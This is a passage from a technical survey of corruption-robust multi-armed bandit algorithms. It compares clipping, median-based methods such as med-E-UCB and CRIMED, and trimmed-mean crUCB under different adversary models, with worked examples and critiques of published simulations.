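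Strictly speaking, the theorems don't apply, because their proofs assume that each error is at most 1 in size. Dividing every reward by a million would restore that limit, but it would also shrink the gaps by the same factor. In the original units, the part of the regret that doesn't depend on corruption would then grow by a factor of 10^12. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers a stronger adversary, who sees which arm the algorithm chose, but still caps each change at 1 and the total at C.

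Some of these algorithms may well do better than their theorems guarantee. In layered elimination, a single outlier most likely lands in the fastest copy, and the slower copies later correct the error. BARBAR stops using the outlier after one epoch. Tsallis-INF recovers more slowly, because a false loss of 1,000,000 on the best arm counts against that arm until the other arms' totals have nearly caught up. That takes about a million rounds or more, since no genuine loss exceeds 1.

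If outliers recur, though, every copy and epoch receives roughly the same share of false rewards, no matter how the algorithm divides up the rounds. C then grows in proportion to T, and so do all the bounds in the table.

### Clipping to a known range

If the designer knows the range of genuine rewards, the algorithm can clip each observed reward outside it to the nearest end of the range. Clipping never makes an error larger, because the clean reward lies inside the range, and it caps each error at the range's width B. If genuine rewards lie in [0, 1], for example, a corrupted reward of 1,000,000 becomes 1, and the corruption budget it uses falls from about 1,000,000 to at most 1.

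Clipping is enough to protect even plain UCB against isolated outliers. By the formula in the previous section, an error must exceed nΔ + √(2n ln T) to starve an arm with n pulls. In a run of a million rounds, that threshold is more than 5 even after a single pull, and a clipped error is at most 1.

At a constant attack rate, clipping leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. If the adversary moves a share ρ of an arm's rewards to one end of a range of width B, the arm's sample mean shifts by up to ρB. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) illustrates this with a survey of academic salaries that range from zero to a million dollars. If 10% of the answers are false, the mean can be off by about 100,000 dollars, which may well hide the differences between departments that the survey was meant to find.

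The headlines from the first section show how narrow the range has to be. A holds readers for 2.0 minutes on average and B for 1.7. Suppose the site clips reading times at 30 minutes and 1% of each headline's records are false. If B's false records are all 30 minutes and A's are all 0, B's sample mean tends to 0.99 × 1.7 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.983 and A's to 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.980, so the worse headline ranks first.

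The order of two arms stays correct as long as ρB is less than (1 − ρ)Δ, which here requires a cap below 29.7 minutes. A 10-minute cap would satisfy this, but some people do read for longer, and clipping their times lowers the mean of the headline that attracts them. A low cap therefore brings back the problem of heavy tails, where the extreme rewards matter.

### Contamination and an arm's first pulls

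The contamination model limits how often rewards are false, but not how large they are. A share ρ of rewards may take any value, so a false reward of 1,000,000 counts the same as a false reward of 2. The algorithm needs to know an upper limit on ρ, because Agrawal and colleagues proved that without one, nobody can construct a valid confidence interval for an arm's clean mean. But BARBAR and its successors do not need to know the total corruption C. Contamination also sets a smallest gap between arms that any algorithm can detect, however long it runs.

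Two versions of this assumption are in use, differing in what can happen to an arm's first few pulls. Altschuler, Basu and Agrawal, each with colleagues, use a *coin-flip model* like that of Guan and colleagues, in which each pull has an independent chance ρ of returning a false reward. An arm's first reward may then be the million. With ten arms and ρ = 5%, the chance that at least one arm starts with a false reward is 40%. No estimator can help at that point, since the median of a single number is that number.

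The danger falls quickly with more pulls. After three pulls, the chance that most of an arm's rewards are false is 0.7%, so with ten arms there is a 7% chance that this happens to at least one. After 15 pulls, the chance is about one in five million per arm. Algorithms for the coin-flip model therefore need forced exploration, meaning pulls they make regardless of the estimates.

Niss and Tewari instead require that, after every round, at most a share ρ of the rewards an arm has given so far are false. At ρ = 5%, an arm's first 19 rewards must be genuine, because one false value among 19 would exceed 5%. The 20th may be false, but a second false reward can come no earlier than the 40th pull.

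The adversary can also save its corruptions for later. At ρ = 5%, it may corrupt five rewards in a row after 100 genuine ones. The previous section's example, in which the tenth reward appeared as −1,000, is possible under this cap only if ρ is at least 10%.

The cap guarantees that the first rewards contain no outliers, but a 20th reward of −1,000,000 still pulls the sample mean down to about −50,000.

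Few real sources of error would stay within such a cap. A logging fault or a careless survey answer is as likely on the first pull as on the hundredth, which fits the coin-flip model better. Niss and Tewari tested their algorithms, two versions of UCB with robust means, under coin-flip corruption that exceeded their cap. In runs of 1,000 rounds with five arms and ρ at 5% or 10%, the corruption affected both only slightly.

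When the adversary put all its false rewards at the beginning of the run, every algorithm tested did poorly, though Tsallis-INF and EXP3++, another algorithm meant for both clean and adversarial rewards, recovered somewhat. Niss and Tewari left defending against this attack in short runs as an open problem. They excluded BARBAR, which was designed to withstand it, because its first epoch, in which it pulls arms entirely at random, is longer than their 1,000-round runs. That epoch would last about 42,000 rounds with five arms and a 10% failure probability, according to the formula for λ.

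### What the adversary knows

In the coin-flip model, the harm also depends on what the adversary can see and influence. Altschuler and colleagues distinguish three cases. In one, an *oblivious* adversary fixes the distributions of the false rewards before the run starts. This case describes measurement errors and software bugs, which don't react to what happens during the run.

A *prescient* adversary knows all the clean rewards and all the coin flips, past and future, and uses them to choose the false values. Such an adversary can arise when the complete data set already exists and the algorithm receives it piece by piece. It still cannot influence which rewards are false.

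A *malicious* adversary can make the chance of corrupting a reward depend on its clean value, as long as the overall probability of corruption stays at ρ. Altschuler and colleagues have in mind hackers who put more effort into some records than into others.

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the corruption rate ρ is 10%. If an oblivious adversary replaces rewards with 0, half of the rewards it replaces were already 0, so the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.45. A malicious adversary corrupts only the 1s, replacing a fifth of them with 0, so the mean falls to 0.4.

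Altschuler and colleagues studied how many pulls it takes to find the arm with the highest clean median. They chose the median because arbitrary corruption makes the clean mean impossible to estimate without further assumptions. The number of pulls is the same, up to constants, whether the adversary is oblivious or prescient. Foresight helps the adversary little because it can shift a median furthest by putting every false value far out on one side, which requires no knowledge of the data. Against a malicious adversary, the result is worse by at most a factor of about two.

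## The sample median

The sample median is the simplest robust replacement for the sample mean. Its breakdown point is close to one half, but a smaller share of outliers can still shift it, and an algorithm that ranks arms by their medians has to allow for the size of that shift.

### How far false rewards can move the median

Suppose an arm has given 100 clean rewards, and take the 50th smallest as the median. An adversary may replace ten of them. It can raise the median most by replacing the ten smallest rewards with huge numbers, which makes the old 60th smallest value the new median. It can lower the median most by replacing the ten largest rewards with huge negative numbers, which makes the old 40th smallest value the new median. Making the false values even more extreme doesn't move the median any further.

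The same holds for any share s of false rewards below one half. At least half of the observed rewards lie at or below the observed median, and at most a share s of all rewards are false, so clean rewards at or below the median make up at least 1/2 − s of the total. The median therefore can't fall below the clean rewards' (1/2 − s)-quantile. By the same argument from the other end, it can't rise above their (1/2 + s)-quantile. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and s = 10%, these limits are about 0.25 on either side of the true median.

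With a finite number of rewards, the quantiles themselves vary from sample to sample. Guan and colleagues proved a bound that covers both effects. Write F(x) for the probability that a clean reward is at most x, and q(p) for the p-quantile of the clean distribution. If at most a share s of an arm's n rewards are false, then for any a > 0

P(median ≤ q(1/2 − s) − a) ≤ exp(−2n d²), where d = 1/2 − s − F(q(1/2 − s) − a),

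and a mirror-image bound limits how far the median can rise above q(1/2 + s).

The proof counts the clean rewards below the point q(1/2 − s) − a. The median can fall below this point only if at least a share 1/2 − s of the clean rewards does, and the expected share is smaller than that by d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded random values, limits the probability of this to exp(−2n d²). For normal rewards with σ = 1, s = 10%, a = 0.5 and n = 100, d is 0.174 and the bound is about 0.2%. The bound does not depend on the size of the false rewards.

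If the clean distribution has density at least l near its median, between the quantile and the point a distance a below it, then d is at least l·a and the bound becomes exp(−2n l² a²). The mean of n sub-Gaussian rewards with σ = 1/(2l) satisfies the same bound. UCB can therefore keep its usual form of bonus, √(ω ln t / n), and any ω of at least 2/l² keeps the probability of a misestimate larger than the bonus to at most t⁻⁴, as in ordinary UCB.

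The limits 1/2 ± s are wider than necessary when rewards are corrupted at random, regardless of their values, because about half of the lost rewards then come from each side of the median. Altschuler and colleagues showed that an adversary can then move the long-run median no further than the quantile 1/(2(1 − ρ)), or its mirror image below the median. At ρ = 10% that is the 55.6% quantile instead of the 60% quantile, and for normal rewards the median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations instead of 0.25. Only the malicious adversary, whose chance of corrupting a reward depends on the reward's value, can reach 1/2 ± ρ. In the model of Guan and colleagues, corruption doesn't depend on the rewards' values, so their bound is roughly twice as wide as necessary.

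### Why the median alone doesn't rescue UCB

The obvious algorithm is UCB with the median in place of the mean. Kapoor, Patel and Kar proposed it as RUCB-MAB in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (2019). Guan and colleagues describe it as suited to attacks of limited size and showed that a simple attack of unlimited size defeats it.

The adversary subtracts an enormous number from the best arm's reward whenever it can, and leaves all other arms alone. With probability ρ, it can do this on the arm's first pull, and the arm's median is then that one corrupted reward. If that reward is −1,000 and another arm's median is 0, the best arm's bonus √(2 ln t) makes up the difference only at about round e^500,000. In at least a fraction ρ of runs, the algorithm effectively never pulls the best arm again, so its expected regret grows linearly with T.

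A second pull doesn't help, because the median of −1,000 and 1 is either −1,000 or −499.5, depending on the convention, and both are far below 0. At least one of the best arm's first two rewards is false with probability 23% at ρ = 0.125 and 51% at ρ = 0.3.

The median works as intended from the third pull on. The table gives the chance that most of an arm's rewards are false.

| Rewards from the arm | ρ = 0.125 | ρ = 0.3 |
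|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 0.25% | 9.9% |
| 25 | 0.0002% | 1.7% |

As with the mean, false rewards that raise a worse arm's estimate do much less damage than those that lower the best arm's, because further pulls of the worse arm correct its estimate. If the best arm starts with low rewards, the algorithm needs forced exploration to keep pulling it.

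A fixed number of forced pulls isn't enough. With nine per arm and ρ = 0.125, the best arm has a 0.25% chance of being starved however long the run is, so the expected loss still grows linearly. The number of forced pulls has to grow with t, and logarithmic growth is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that more than a share s of an arm's m rewards are false is at most exp(−2m(s − ρ)²) for any s above ρ. If m is at least b ln t, this is at most t^(−2b(s−ρ)²), which is no more than t⁻⁴ when b ≥ 2/(s − ρ)².

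### Two algorithms with enough exploration

Guan and colleagues added this schedule to UCB and called the result med-E-UCB, for median-based and exploration-aided. It divides the run into blocks of G rounds and works as follows.

1. At the start, it pulls every arm b ln G times, rounded up.
2. At the start of each later block k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it pulls each arm just often enough to bring its total of forced pulls to b ln((k + 1)G), again rounded up.
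3. In every other round, it pulls the arm with the largest value of median + √(ω ln t / n), where n is the arm's pull count.

With b = 4 and G = 1,000, each arm gets 28 forced pulls at the start, three more at the start of block 1, two more in block 2, and one more in block 3. After 100,000 rounds the total is 47, so the last 99 blocks add only 19 forced pulls per arm.

Their regret bound needs the arms to differ by more than corruption can hide. For some share s larger than ρ, the (1/2 − s)-quantile of the best arm's clean rewards has to lie above the (1/2 + s)-quantile of every other arm's. Call the distance between these two quantiles g_i for arm i. The densities must also be at least l within some distance ξ of the quantiles. If b ≥ 2/(s − ρ)², b ≥ ω/ξ² and ω ≥ 2/l², then for T larger than G

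R_T ≤ Σ_i Δ_i · [b ln(2T) + 4ω ln T / g_i² + 2 + 2π²/3].

The first term in the brackets counts forced pulls. The other terms come from the usual UCB analysis, with g_i in place of the gap. The condition b ≥ ω/ξ² keeps the bonus below ξ, so the algorithm stays in the region where the density is known to be at least l.

The expected regret is logarithmic in T, although the number of false rewards grows in proportion to T and each can be of any size. A companion theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of a single run is of order ln T + 1/δ, so the chance of a regret above a large x falls roughly like 1/x. Fan and Glynn found the same rate for optimized algorithms on clean data.

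The second algorithm, med-epsilon-greedy, pulls each arm c times (rounded up), then explores at rate cK/t, using medians in place of means. It needs no new exploration schedule because ordinary epsilon-greedy with this rate already gives every arm a number of random pulls that grows like c ln t, as many as the median estimates need. The algorithm's regret is at most c·Σ_i Δ_i ln T plus terms that don't depend on T.

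The conditions are somewhat weaker than for med-E-UCB. For some s > ρ, there must be a reward level x₀ such that the best arm's reward falls below x₀ with probability less than 1/2 − s, and every other arm's reward does so with probability more than 1/2 + s. No condition on the density is needed. The constant c must exceed 20, 2/(s − ρ)², and 2/m² for every arm, where m is the distance between the arm's probability of falling below x₀ and its bound (1/2 − s for the best arm, 1/2 + s for the others).

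### The simulations and the radio test

Guan and colleagues tested both algorithms on ten arms with normal rewards of variance 1 and means of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. The adversary attacked each round with probability 0.125 in one set of runs and 0.3 in another. For each attack, it subtracted a random number between 0 and 1,800 from the reward if the algorithm had pulled the best arm, and added the number otherwise. Each algorithm ran for 100,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

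This attack reverses the ranking of the means. At ρ = 0.125 it shifts each arm's sample mean by 112.5 on average, so the best arm's mean tends to −92.5 and the second-best arm's to 130.5. The medians move much less. Even at ρ = 0.3 they stay in the right order, with the best arm's median tending to about 19.4 and the second-best arm's to about 18.6.

Only med-E-UCB (with b = 4 and ω = 4) and med-epsilon-greedy (with c = 10) had logarithmic regret, and their share of pulls of the best arm approached 100%. Regret grew linearly for

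- UCB and epsilon-greedy with sample means;
- RUCB-MAB;
- EXP3, a randomized algorithm for rewards that an adversary sets within a limited range;
- the heavy-tail algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues with Catoni's estimator.

Of the two successful algorithms, med-E-UCB did slightly better. Its forced pulls alone lost about 4,200 units of reward over the run, while the initial and random pulls of med-epsilon-greedy lost about 7,100. Choosing arms at random throughout would have lost 900,000.

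These results are better than the theorems guarantee. For normal rewards, the ready-made version of the guarantee requires an attack rate ρ < Φ(Δ/(4σ)) − 1/2, where Δ is the smallest gap and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is at most x. With a gap of 2 and σ = 1, this covers attack rates up to about 0.19, which includes the runs at 0.125 but not those at 0.3. Even at 0.125, the guarantee requires b ≥ 453 and ω ≥ 119, while the experiment used 4 for both. With the required values, the first set of forced pulls would last about 49,000 rounds, half of the run.

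The general theorem does not fix s and covers attack rates up to about 0.34 at this gap. But at ρ = 0.3 the remaining margin s − ρ is at most 0.041, and b must be at least 1,170. The initial forced pulls would take about 139,000 rounds, more than the whole experiment. For med-epsilon-greedy, the theorem requires c to exceed about 4,600 at ρ = 0.3, while the simulation used c = 10.

So the simulations are separate evidence that much less exploration can be enough, and at ρ = 0.3 the evidence is not very strong. With b = 4 and G = 1,000, there is a 2% chance that at least half of the best arm's first 28 rewards are false. A set of 20 runs could easily contain no such case. (The paper gives G as 1,000 in the main text and 10,000 in an appendix. The larger value would mean 37 initial pulls and a smaller risk.)

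The same group also tested the algorithms on real radios. A transmitter and a receiver had to find the clearest of five channels while a jammer attacked their packets, again at rates of 0.125 and 0.3. The reward was the signal-to-noise ratio, which averaged 41, 37, 35, 31 and 28 decibels on the five channels without jamming and between 5 and 10 decibels with it. The hardware allowed one packet every two seconds, so a run had only 2,000 rounds.

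Both median algorithms eventually chose the best channel nearly every time, while RUCB-MAB and the two algorithms based on sample means had higher regret. If the jammer hits every channel equally often, its attack is milder than the one in the simulations. The sample means then keep their order in the long run, as with the pages left open overnight, but early sample means are unreliable. At ρ = 0.125, the gap between the two best channels shrinks from 4 decibels to 3.5, while the standard deviation of a good channel's rewards rises from 1 to about 11. The researchers call the regret of their two algorithms logarithmic here too, but 2,000 rounds are few for distinguishing logarithmic growth from slow linear growth.

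### CRIMED

CRIMED, the algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues, also estimates each arm by its median but has a different rule for choosing the next arm. It extends IMED, which Honda and Takemura published in 2015. IMED gives each arm the index

n · D + ln n,

where n is the arm's pull count and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's estimated reward distribution and the nearest one whose mean matches the leader's. It then pulls the arm with the *smallest* index. For the leader D is 0 and the index is just ln n, which is close to ln T once the leader has most of the pulls. An inferior arm's index stays below that until n·D is roughly ln T, so the arm gets about ln T / D pulls. This is the Lai–Robbins minimum from the first section, and IMED reaches it without computing any confidence interval.

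CRIMED assumes that clean rewards are normal with a known variance and that each observed reward is false with a known probability ρ. It replaces the means with medians and redefines D as the smallest divergence between the two arms that any choice of false rewards could produce, because an adversary can make the arms' observed distributions more alike than the clean ones. Corruption may also have shrunk the difference between the two medians, so CRIMED first adds back the most that it could have shrunk.

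For example, let σ = 1 and ρ = 5%. The leader has had 10,000 pulls, so its index is ln 10,000 = 9.21. Another arm's median is 1 lower. Adding back 0.13 for corruption gives a difference of 1.13, for which D is about 0.336. After 18 pulls the arm's index is 18 × 0.336 + ln 18 = 8.94, which is below the leader's, so CRIMED pulls the arm once more. That raises its index to 9.33, and CRIMED returns to the leader. With clean data and ρ = 0, D would be 0.5 and CRIMED would stop pulling the arm after 14 pulls.

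This D never exceeds (1 − 2ρ)·ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 4.5 at ρ = 1%, however far apart the two medians are. The ordinary divergence, by contrast, grows with the square of the distance between the arms. D is limited because a single reward can't be stronger evidence than the odds that it is genuine, which are 99 to 1 at ρ = 1%.

One outlier therefore can't stop CRIMED from pulling an arm for e^500,000 rounds, as happens with RUCB-MAB. Suppose ρ = 1% and the best arm's first reward appears as −20. The arm's index is then 4.5, and CRIMED tries it again once the leader has had about 90 pulls. If the second reward is clean, the median of the two is still far too low, and the index rises to 9.7. CRIMED tries the arm a third time once the leader has had about 16,300 pulls. If that reward is also clean, the median of the three is a clean reward.

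Agrawal and colleagues still included forced pulls at the start, because their proof requires them. Their bound on the median's error applies only up to one standard deviation beyond the unavoidable shift. The chance that false rewards form a majority doesn't depend on how extreme they are, so very large errors are no rarer than moderately large ones. For 10,000 rounds and ρ = 1%, their formula gives about 110 forced pulls of each arm. This number grows slightly more slowly than ln T, so it doesn't affect the leading term of the regret. That term is the best possible for any ρ below one half, provided the gaps exceed a minimum that depends on ρ.

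They suspected that the algorithm itself doesn't need the forced pulls and also tested a version, CRIMED\*, that pulls each arm only once at the start. They compared both versions with plain IMED, which uses sample means, and with the UCB-type algorithm of Basu and colleagues, which uses Huber's estimator. All three tests had three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and ρ = 1%, and each test had 100 runs of 10,000 rounds.

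- In the mildest setting, the false rewards were near the genuine ones, centred on 1 for the two worse arms and 0.8 for the best. The best arm's sample mean was still the highest, and every algorithm had logarithmic regret, including IMED.
- In the next setting, the false rewards centred on 10 for the worse arms and −20 for the best. The long-run sample means became 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, which puts the best arm last, and IMED's regret was linear. The three robust algorithms kept logarithmic regret.
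- The last setting used the same centres but drew the false rewards from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The results were much the same as with normal outliers.

Both versions of CRIMED beat the algorithm of Basu and colleagues, and CRIMED\* did slightly better than the other version. This result is only weak support for dropping the forced pulls in general. At ρ = 1%, one of the best arm's first two rewards is false in only about two runs out of 100. In those runs CRIMED\* could neglect the arm until the end, because the wait of 16,300 pulls is longer than the run, but such a loss barely shows in an average over 100 runs. A fair test would need a higher attack rate, such as the 0.125 and 0.3 used by Guan and colleagues.

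### The median is not the mean

Regret depends on mean rewards, and so far the arm with the highest mean has also had the highest median. This is always true for normal rewards, because the mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal. It is often false for the rewards that websites collect.

If visitors click one advert 2% of the time and another 5%, the median reward is the same for both. A click counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so more than half of each advert's rewards are 0 and both medians are 0, however many clean rewards the algorithm collects. Under med-E-UCB only the bonuses differ, so the algorithm shows the adverts about equally often. Over a million visitors it collects about 35,000 clicks, compared with 50,000 from showing only the better advert. For rewards of 0 or 1, the medians of two arms differ only if one succeeds more than half the time and the other less.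 The median also fails on the heavy-tailed arms in the previous section that gave either 50 or 0.

When rewards are skewed, the median can rank arms in the wrong order even if none of the data is corrupted. Suppose the time readers spend on headline A follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.0 minutes, so many visits are short and a few are long. The median is then only 1.39 minutes. If the times for headline B are spread symmetrically around 1.7 minutes, its mean and median are both 1.7. An algorithm that compares medians will settle on B and lose an average of 0.3 minutes per visitor for as long as it runs.

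Guan and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems by assuming that the arm with the highest mean has a lower quantile above every other arm's upper quantile, which rules out both examples. Agrawal and colleagues expect their results to extend to other symmetric distributions with a single peak. They leave the question open for skewed rewards, because an estimator would have to balance the error from corruption against the error from asymmetry.

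A mean of medians is a partial remedy for clicks. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) uses it for sites that show a ranked list from which each visitor picks an item. The algorithm splits an item's clicks and non-clicks at random into small blocks, takes the median of each block, and averages these medians. The median of a block of three is 1 if at least two visitors clicked, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³ for a click rate of p. This gives 0.12% and 0.73% for the two adverts, so the order is right again. Because the average rises with p in a known way, it can be converted back into a click rate.

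The resulting regret is of order KC + Σ_i ln T / Δ_i for a corruption budget C, the same form as BARBAR's. The method needs a clean majority in every block, but at a constant attack rate many blocks won't have one. At ρ = 0.125, false rewards outnumber true ones in 4.3% of blocks of three, about seven times the difference between 0.12% and 0.73%.

Altschuler and colleagues avoid the conflict because their goal is the highest clean median, not the highest total reward. The researcher in their salary survey is choosing a department to work in. The researcher will draw one salary, which is unlikely to be among the few very high ones, so the median suits this purpose better than the mean. A website, by contrast, adds up all its clicks or reading minutes, so a rare large reward counts in full.

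Their algorithm adapts successive elimination, a method close to active arm elimination. It first pulls every arm a minimum number of times, because the median's guarantee doesn't hold for very small samples. It then drops any arm whose sample median is below the highest one by more than a threshold that shrinks like 1/√n as the pull count n grows. With high probability, the last arm left has the highest median of uncorrupted rewards, as long as the gaps between these medians are larger than the error corruption can cause.

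To set the threshold, the algorithm needs upper limits on ρ, on how flat the distributions are near their medians, and on their spread. Spread here means the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the rewards from their median, because the standard deviation is as vulnerable to outliers as the mean is. The paper concedes that the limits on flatness and spread would be hard or even impossible to estimate in practice, so the designer has to supply them from knowledge of the problem.

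## Trimmed means and the shorth mean

The median resists outliers but can rank skewed arms in the wrong order. A trimmed mean stays closer to the mean because it drops only the extreme rewards and averages the rest.

The *α-trimmed mean* discards the αn smallest and αn largest of an arm's n rewards and averages the rest. Setting α to 0 gives the sample mean, and setting it just under one half gives the median. The *α-shorth mean* averages the rewards inside the shortest interval that holds a share 1 − α of them. It discards only a share α in total, and the discarded rewards can all come from one end.

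Take ten reading times with a mean of 2.0 minutes:

0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.2.

Suppose the visitors who read for 1.4 and 1.9 minutes leave the page open overnight, and the site logs 480 minutes for each. With α = 20%, the trimmed mean discards both 480s and the two shortest genuine times, 0.8 and 1.2. The remaining six values average 2.45. The shorth mean averages the values in the shortest interval that contains eight of them. That interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2, a width of 2.4 minutes, because any other would have to reach 480. The estimate is therefore the average of the eight genuine times, 2.09.

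The shorth mean does worse when the false values lie close to the genuine ones. If an adversary replaces the two shortest times with 3.3, the shortest interval runs from 1.9 to 3.3, which includes both false values and leaves out the genuine 1.4 and 1.6.

| Ten reading times, α = 20% | Sample mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Shorth mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
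| Two become 480 | 97.67 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| The two shortest become 3.3 | 2.46 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.70 |

Skewed rewards are still a problem, though less so than with the median. In the earlier example, headline A had exponential reading times with a mean of 2.0, and headline B's times were symmetric around 1.7. With α = 5%, A's trimmed mean tends to 1.78, so A correctly ranks first. With α = 10%, it tends to 1.66, and B ranks first. The shorth mean discards only A's long visits, so even at α = 5% its estimate for A tends to 1.68 and B ranks first. The trimmed mean correctly ranks the two adverts with click rates of 2% and 5% at α = 1%, but at α = 10% it discards every click and both estimates are 0.

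### How much harm a surviving false reward can do

Trimming doesn't remove every false reward, but any that survives lies between two clean ones. Suppose at most αn of an arm's n rewards are false, and one of them survives. The αn rewards discarded at the top are all at least as large as the survivor, and at least one of them is clean, since otherwise there would be αn + 1 false rewards. By the same argument, at least one of the αn rewards discarded at the bottom is clean, and it is no larger than the survivor.

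The bound for the shorth mean is slightly weaker. The remaining clean rewards make up at least a share 1 − α of the list, so the shortest interval can't be wider than their range. It also has to overlap that range, because two separate intervals would together hold more values than the list contains. The shortest interval can therefore include a false reward outside the clean range, but only by a distance no greater than the width of that range.

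Niss and Tewari turned these arguments into error bounds for rewards that are sub-Gaussian with constant σ. If an arm has n rewards in round t, and the share of false ones is at most α < 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − 4/t²

|trimmed mean − μ| ≤ σ/(1 − 2α) · [√(4 ln t / n) + 4α√(6 ln t)].

The first part is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second comes from corruption and trimming, and more data doesn't reduce it. With σ = 1 and α = 5%, an arm with 100 pulls in round 1,000 has a sampling part of 0.58 and a corruption part of 1.43. With 10,000 pulls in round 100,000, the sampling part falls to 0.08, but the corruption part rises to 1.85. The shorth mean, which needs α < 1/3, has the same sampling part, but its corruption part is about 1.5 times as large at α = 5%.

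The factor 4α is the sum of three sources of error. Up to α of the clean rewards are missing because false ones replaced them, trimming discards up to 2α more, and false rewards that remain after trimming contribute up to α. The proof multiplies each of these shares by the largest distance of any clean reward from μ. That distance grows with the number of rewards, which is why ln t appears.

This bound is pessimistic because trimming removes those largest values. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a bound of about σ√(2 ln(2/α)) for the rewards that survive trimming. At α = 5% this is 2.7σ, compared with 6.4σ in round 1,000 under the first bound. The corruption term is then of order σρ√(ln(1/ρ)) and doesn't grow with time.

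### crUCB

Niss and Tewari's algorithm, crUCB (contamination-robust UCB), works like ordinary UCB but with the index

estimate + σ₀/(1 − 2α) · √(4 ln t / n),

where the estimate is the trimmed or the shorth mean and σ₀ is an upper limit on σ that the designer supplies. The bonus contains only the sampling part of the error bound. The corruption part is the same for every arm, so adding it to each index wouldn't change which arm has the largest.

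The regret proof follows the one for ordinary UCB. Once an inferior arm has had 64σ₀² ln T / Δ² pulls, its bonus is at most about a quarter of its gap Δ. If the corruption part of the error is also small compared with the gap, the arm's index stays below the best arm's, except in the rare cases where the error bound fails. Each inferior arm therefore gets at most 64σ₀² ln T / Δ² + 15 pulls on average, and the regret is logarithmic in T. Niss and Tewari also state a regret bound that grows like σ₀√(KT ln T).

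The corruption part is small enough only if α satisfies

ρ ≤ α ≤ Δ / (4(Δ + 4σ₀√(6 ln T))),

where Δ is now the smallest gap. For a gap of 1, σ₀ = 1 and T = 1,000, the upper limit is 0.93%. At that rate, the adversary may not corrupt any of an arm's first 100 rewards under Niss and Tewari's cap on the running share of false ones. The limit falls to 0.67% for a million rounds and 0.55% for a billion, and it tends to zero as T grows. With a gap of 0.1 it is below 0.1% even for T = 1,000. For the shorth mean, 9 replaces the 4 in front of σ₀, which lowers the first figure to 0.42%.

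If clean rewards lie within a distance b of their mean, the largest clean reward can't grow with time. The condition then becomes α ≤ Δ / (4(Δ + 4b)), which doesn't depend on T. For b = 10 and a gap of Δ = 1, α can be at most about 0.6%.

Niss and Tewari also give a bound for any α below one quarter, but it includes a regret term that grows linearly with T. Arms whose gaps are too small to meet the condition may be pulled any number of times. With α = 5%, σ₀ = 1 and T = 1,000, this includes every arm with a gap below 6.4.

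### The simulations

The tests of crUCB went far beyond these conditions. Niss and Tewari had education in mind. A bandit algorithm there might use students' ratings to choose between explanations of a maths problem, and 1,000 rounds already amounts to a large university class. They simulated ratings from 0 to 10 for five arms, with a mean of 9 for the best arm and 8 for the others. Each round's rating was false with probability 5% or 10%, and the false ratings came from ranges that lowered the best arm's average and raised the others'. They gave crUCB the attack rate and set α = ρ.

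The theory gives no useful guarantee for these runs, because the attack rates were more than five times the limit on α and the regret bound exceeds the total possible loss. With σ₀ = 1, the bound allows 457 pulls of each of the four worse arms, or 1,828 in total, but a run has only 1,000 rounds.

Both versions of crUCB nevertheless did well. Without corruption, the UCB-type algorithms clearly beat EXP3, EXP3++ and Tsallis-INF. Tsallis-INF was the best of those three, but its regret rose with the attack rate, while crUCB's changed little. RUCB-MAB, which uses the median in ordinary UCB, performed about as well as crUCB.

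Regret hardly changed when the designer set α too high or slightly too low, and assuming some corruption when there was none raised it only slightly. Regret was more sensitive to σ₀. Setting σ₀ too high raised regret noticeably, but setting it too low often reduced regret, because the standard bonus causes more exploration than these problems require.

These are averages over only ten runs, so a failure that depends on the first pull could easily go unnoticed. At ρ = 5%, the best arm's first rating is false in one run out of 20, so there is a 60% chance that this happened in none of the ten runs.

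No algorithm did well when the adversary put all its false ratings at the start. Trimming probably couldn't help because false ratings made up too much of each arm's early data. At ρ = 5%, the first 50 ratings are false, or about ten per arm if the pulls are spread evenly. An arm needs 200 pulls before ten false ratings make up only 5% of its data, and giving all five arms 200 pulls takes the entire run.

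### Why Guan and colleagues found trimming much worse

Guan and colleagues got much worse results with trimmed means. They tested them in both UCB and epsilon-greedy, using the ten-arm simulation from the previous section. They set α to the attack rate, 12.5% or 30%, and tuned the other parameters for the best result. Both algorithms had much higher regret than the ones that used medians with enough exploration. RUCB-MAB, which had performed about as well as crUCB in the ratings test, had linear regret here.

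The two studies differ in several ways, and neither varied them one at a time, so what follows is an inference from their settings.

The size of the outliers probably matters most. Guan and colleagues used false rewards that were off by 900 on average, while the gap between the two best arms was 2. Niss and Tewari don't report the range of their false ratings. If those ratings stayed on the scale from 0 to 10, no rating of the best arm could be off by more than about 9.

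As with RUCB-MAB in the previous section, a first reward of −900 makes UCB neglect the best arm for the rest of the run, and trimming can't help when an arm has only one reward. With ratings, crUCB recovers more easily from a bad first pull. In round 1,000, with σ₀ = 1 and α = 5%, the bonus of an arm with one pull is 5.8, and the index of a worse arm with 250 pulls is about 8.4. If the best arm's false first rating was 3 or more, crUCB has returned to that arm by then.

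But a lack of forced exploration can't explain why trimmed epsilon-greedy failed, since random pulls were enough for the median version. The more likely cause is setting α equal to ρ. The number of false rewards in a finite sample often exceeds the average. Suppose an arm has 80 rewards, the attack rate is 12.5%, and trimming discards ten at each end. On average ten rewards are false, but the chance of eleven or more is 42%.

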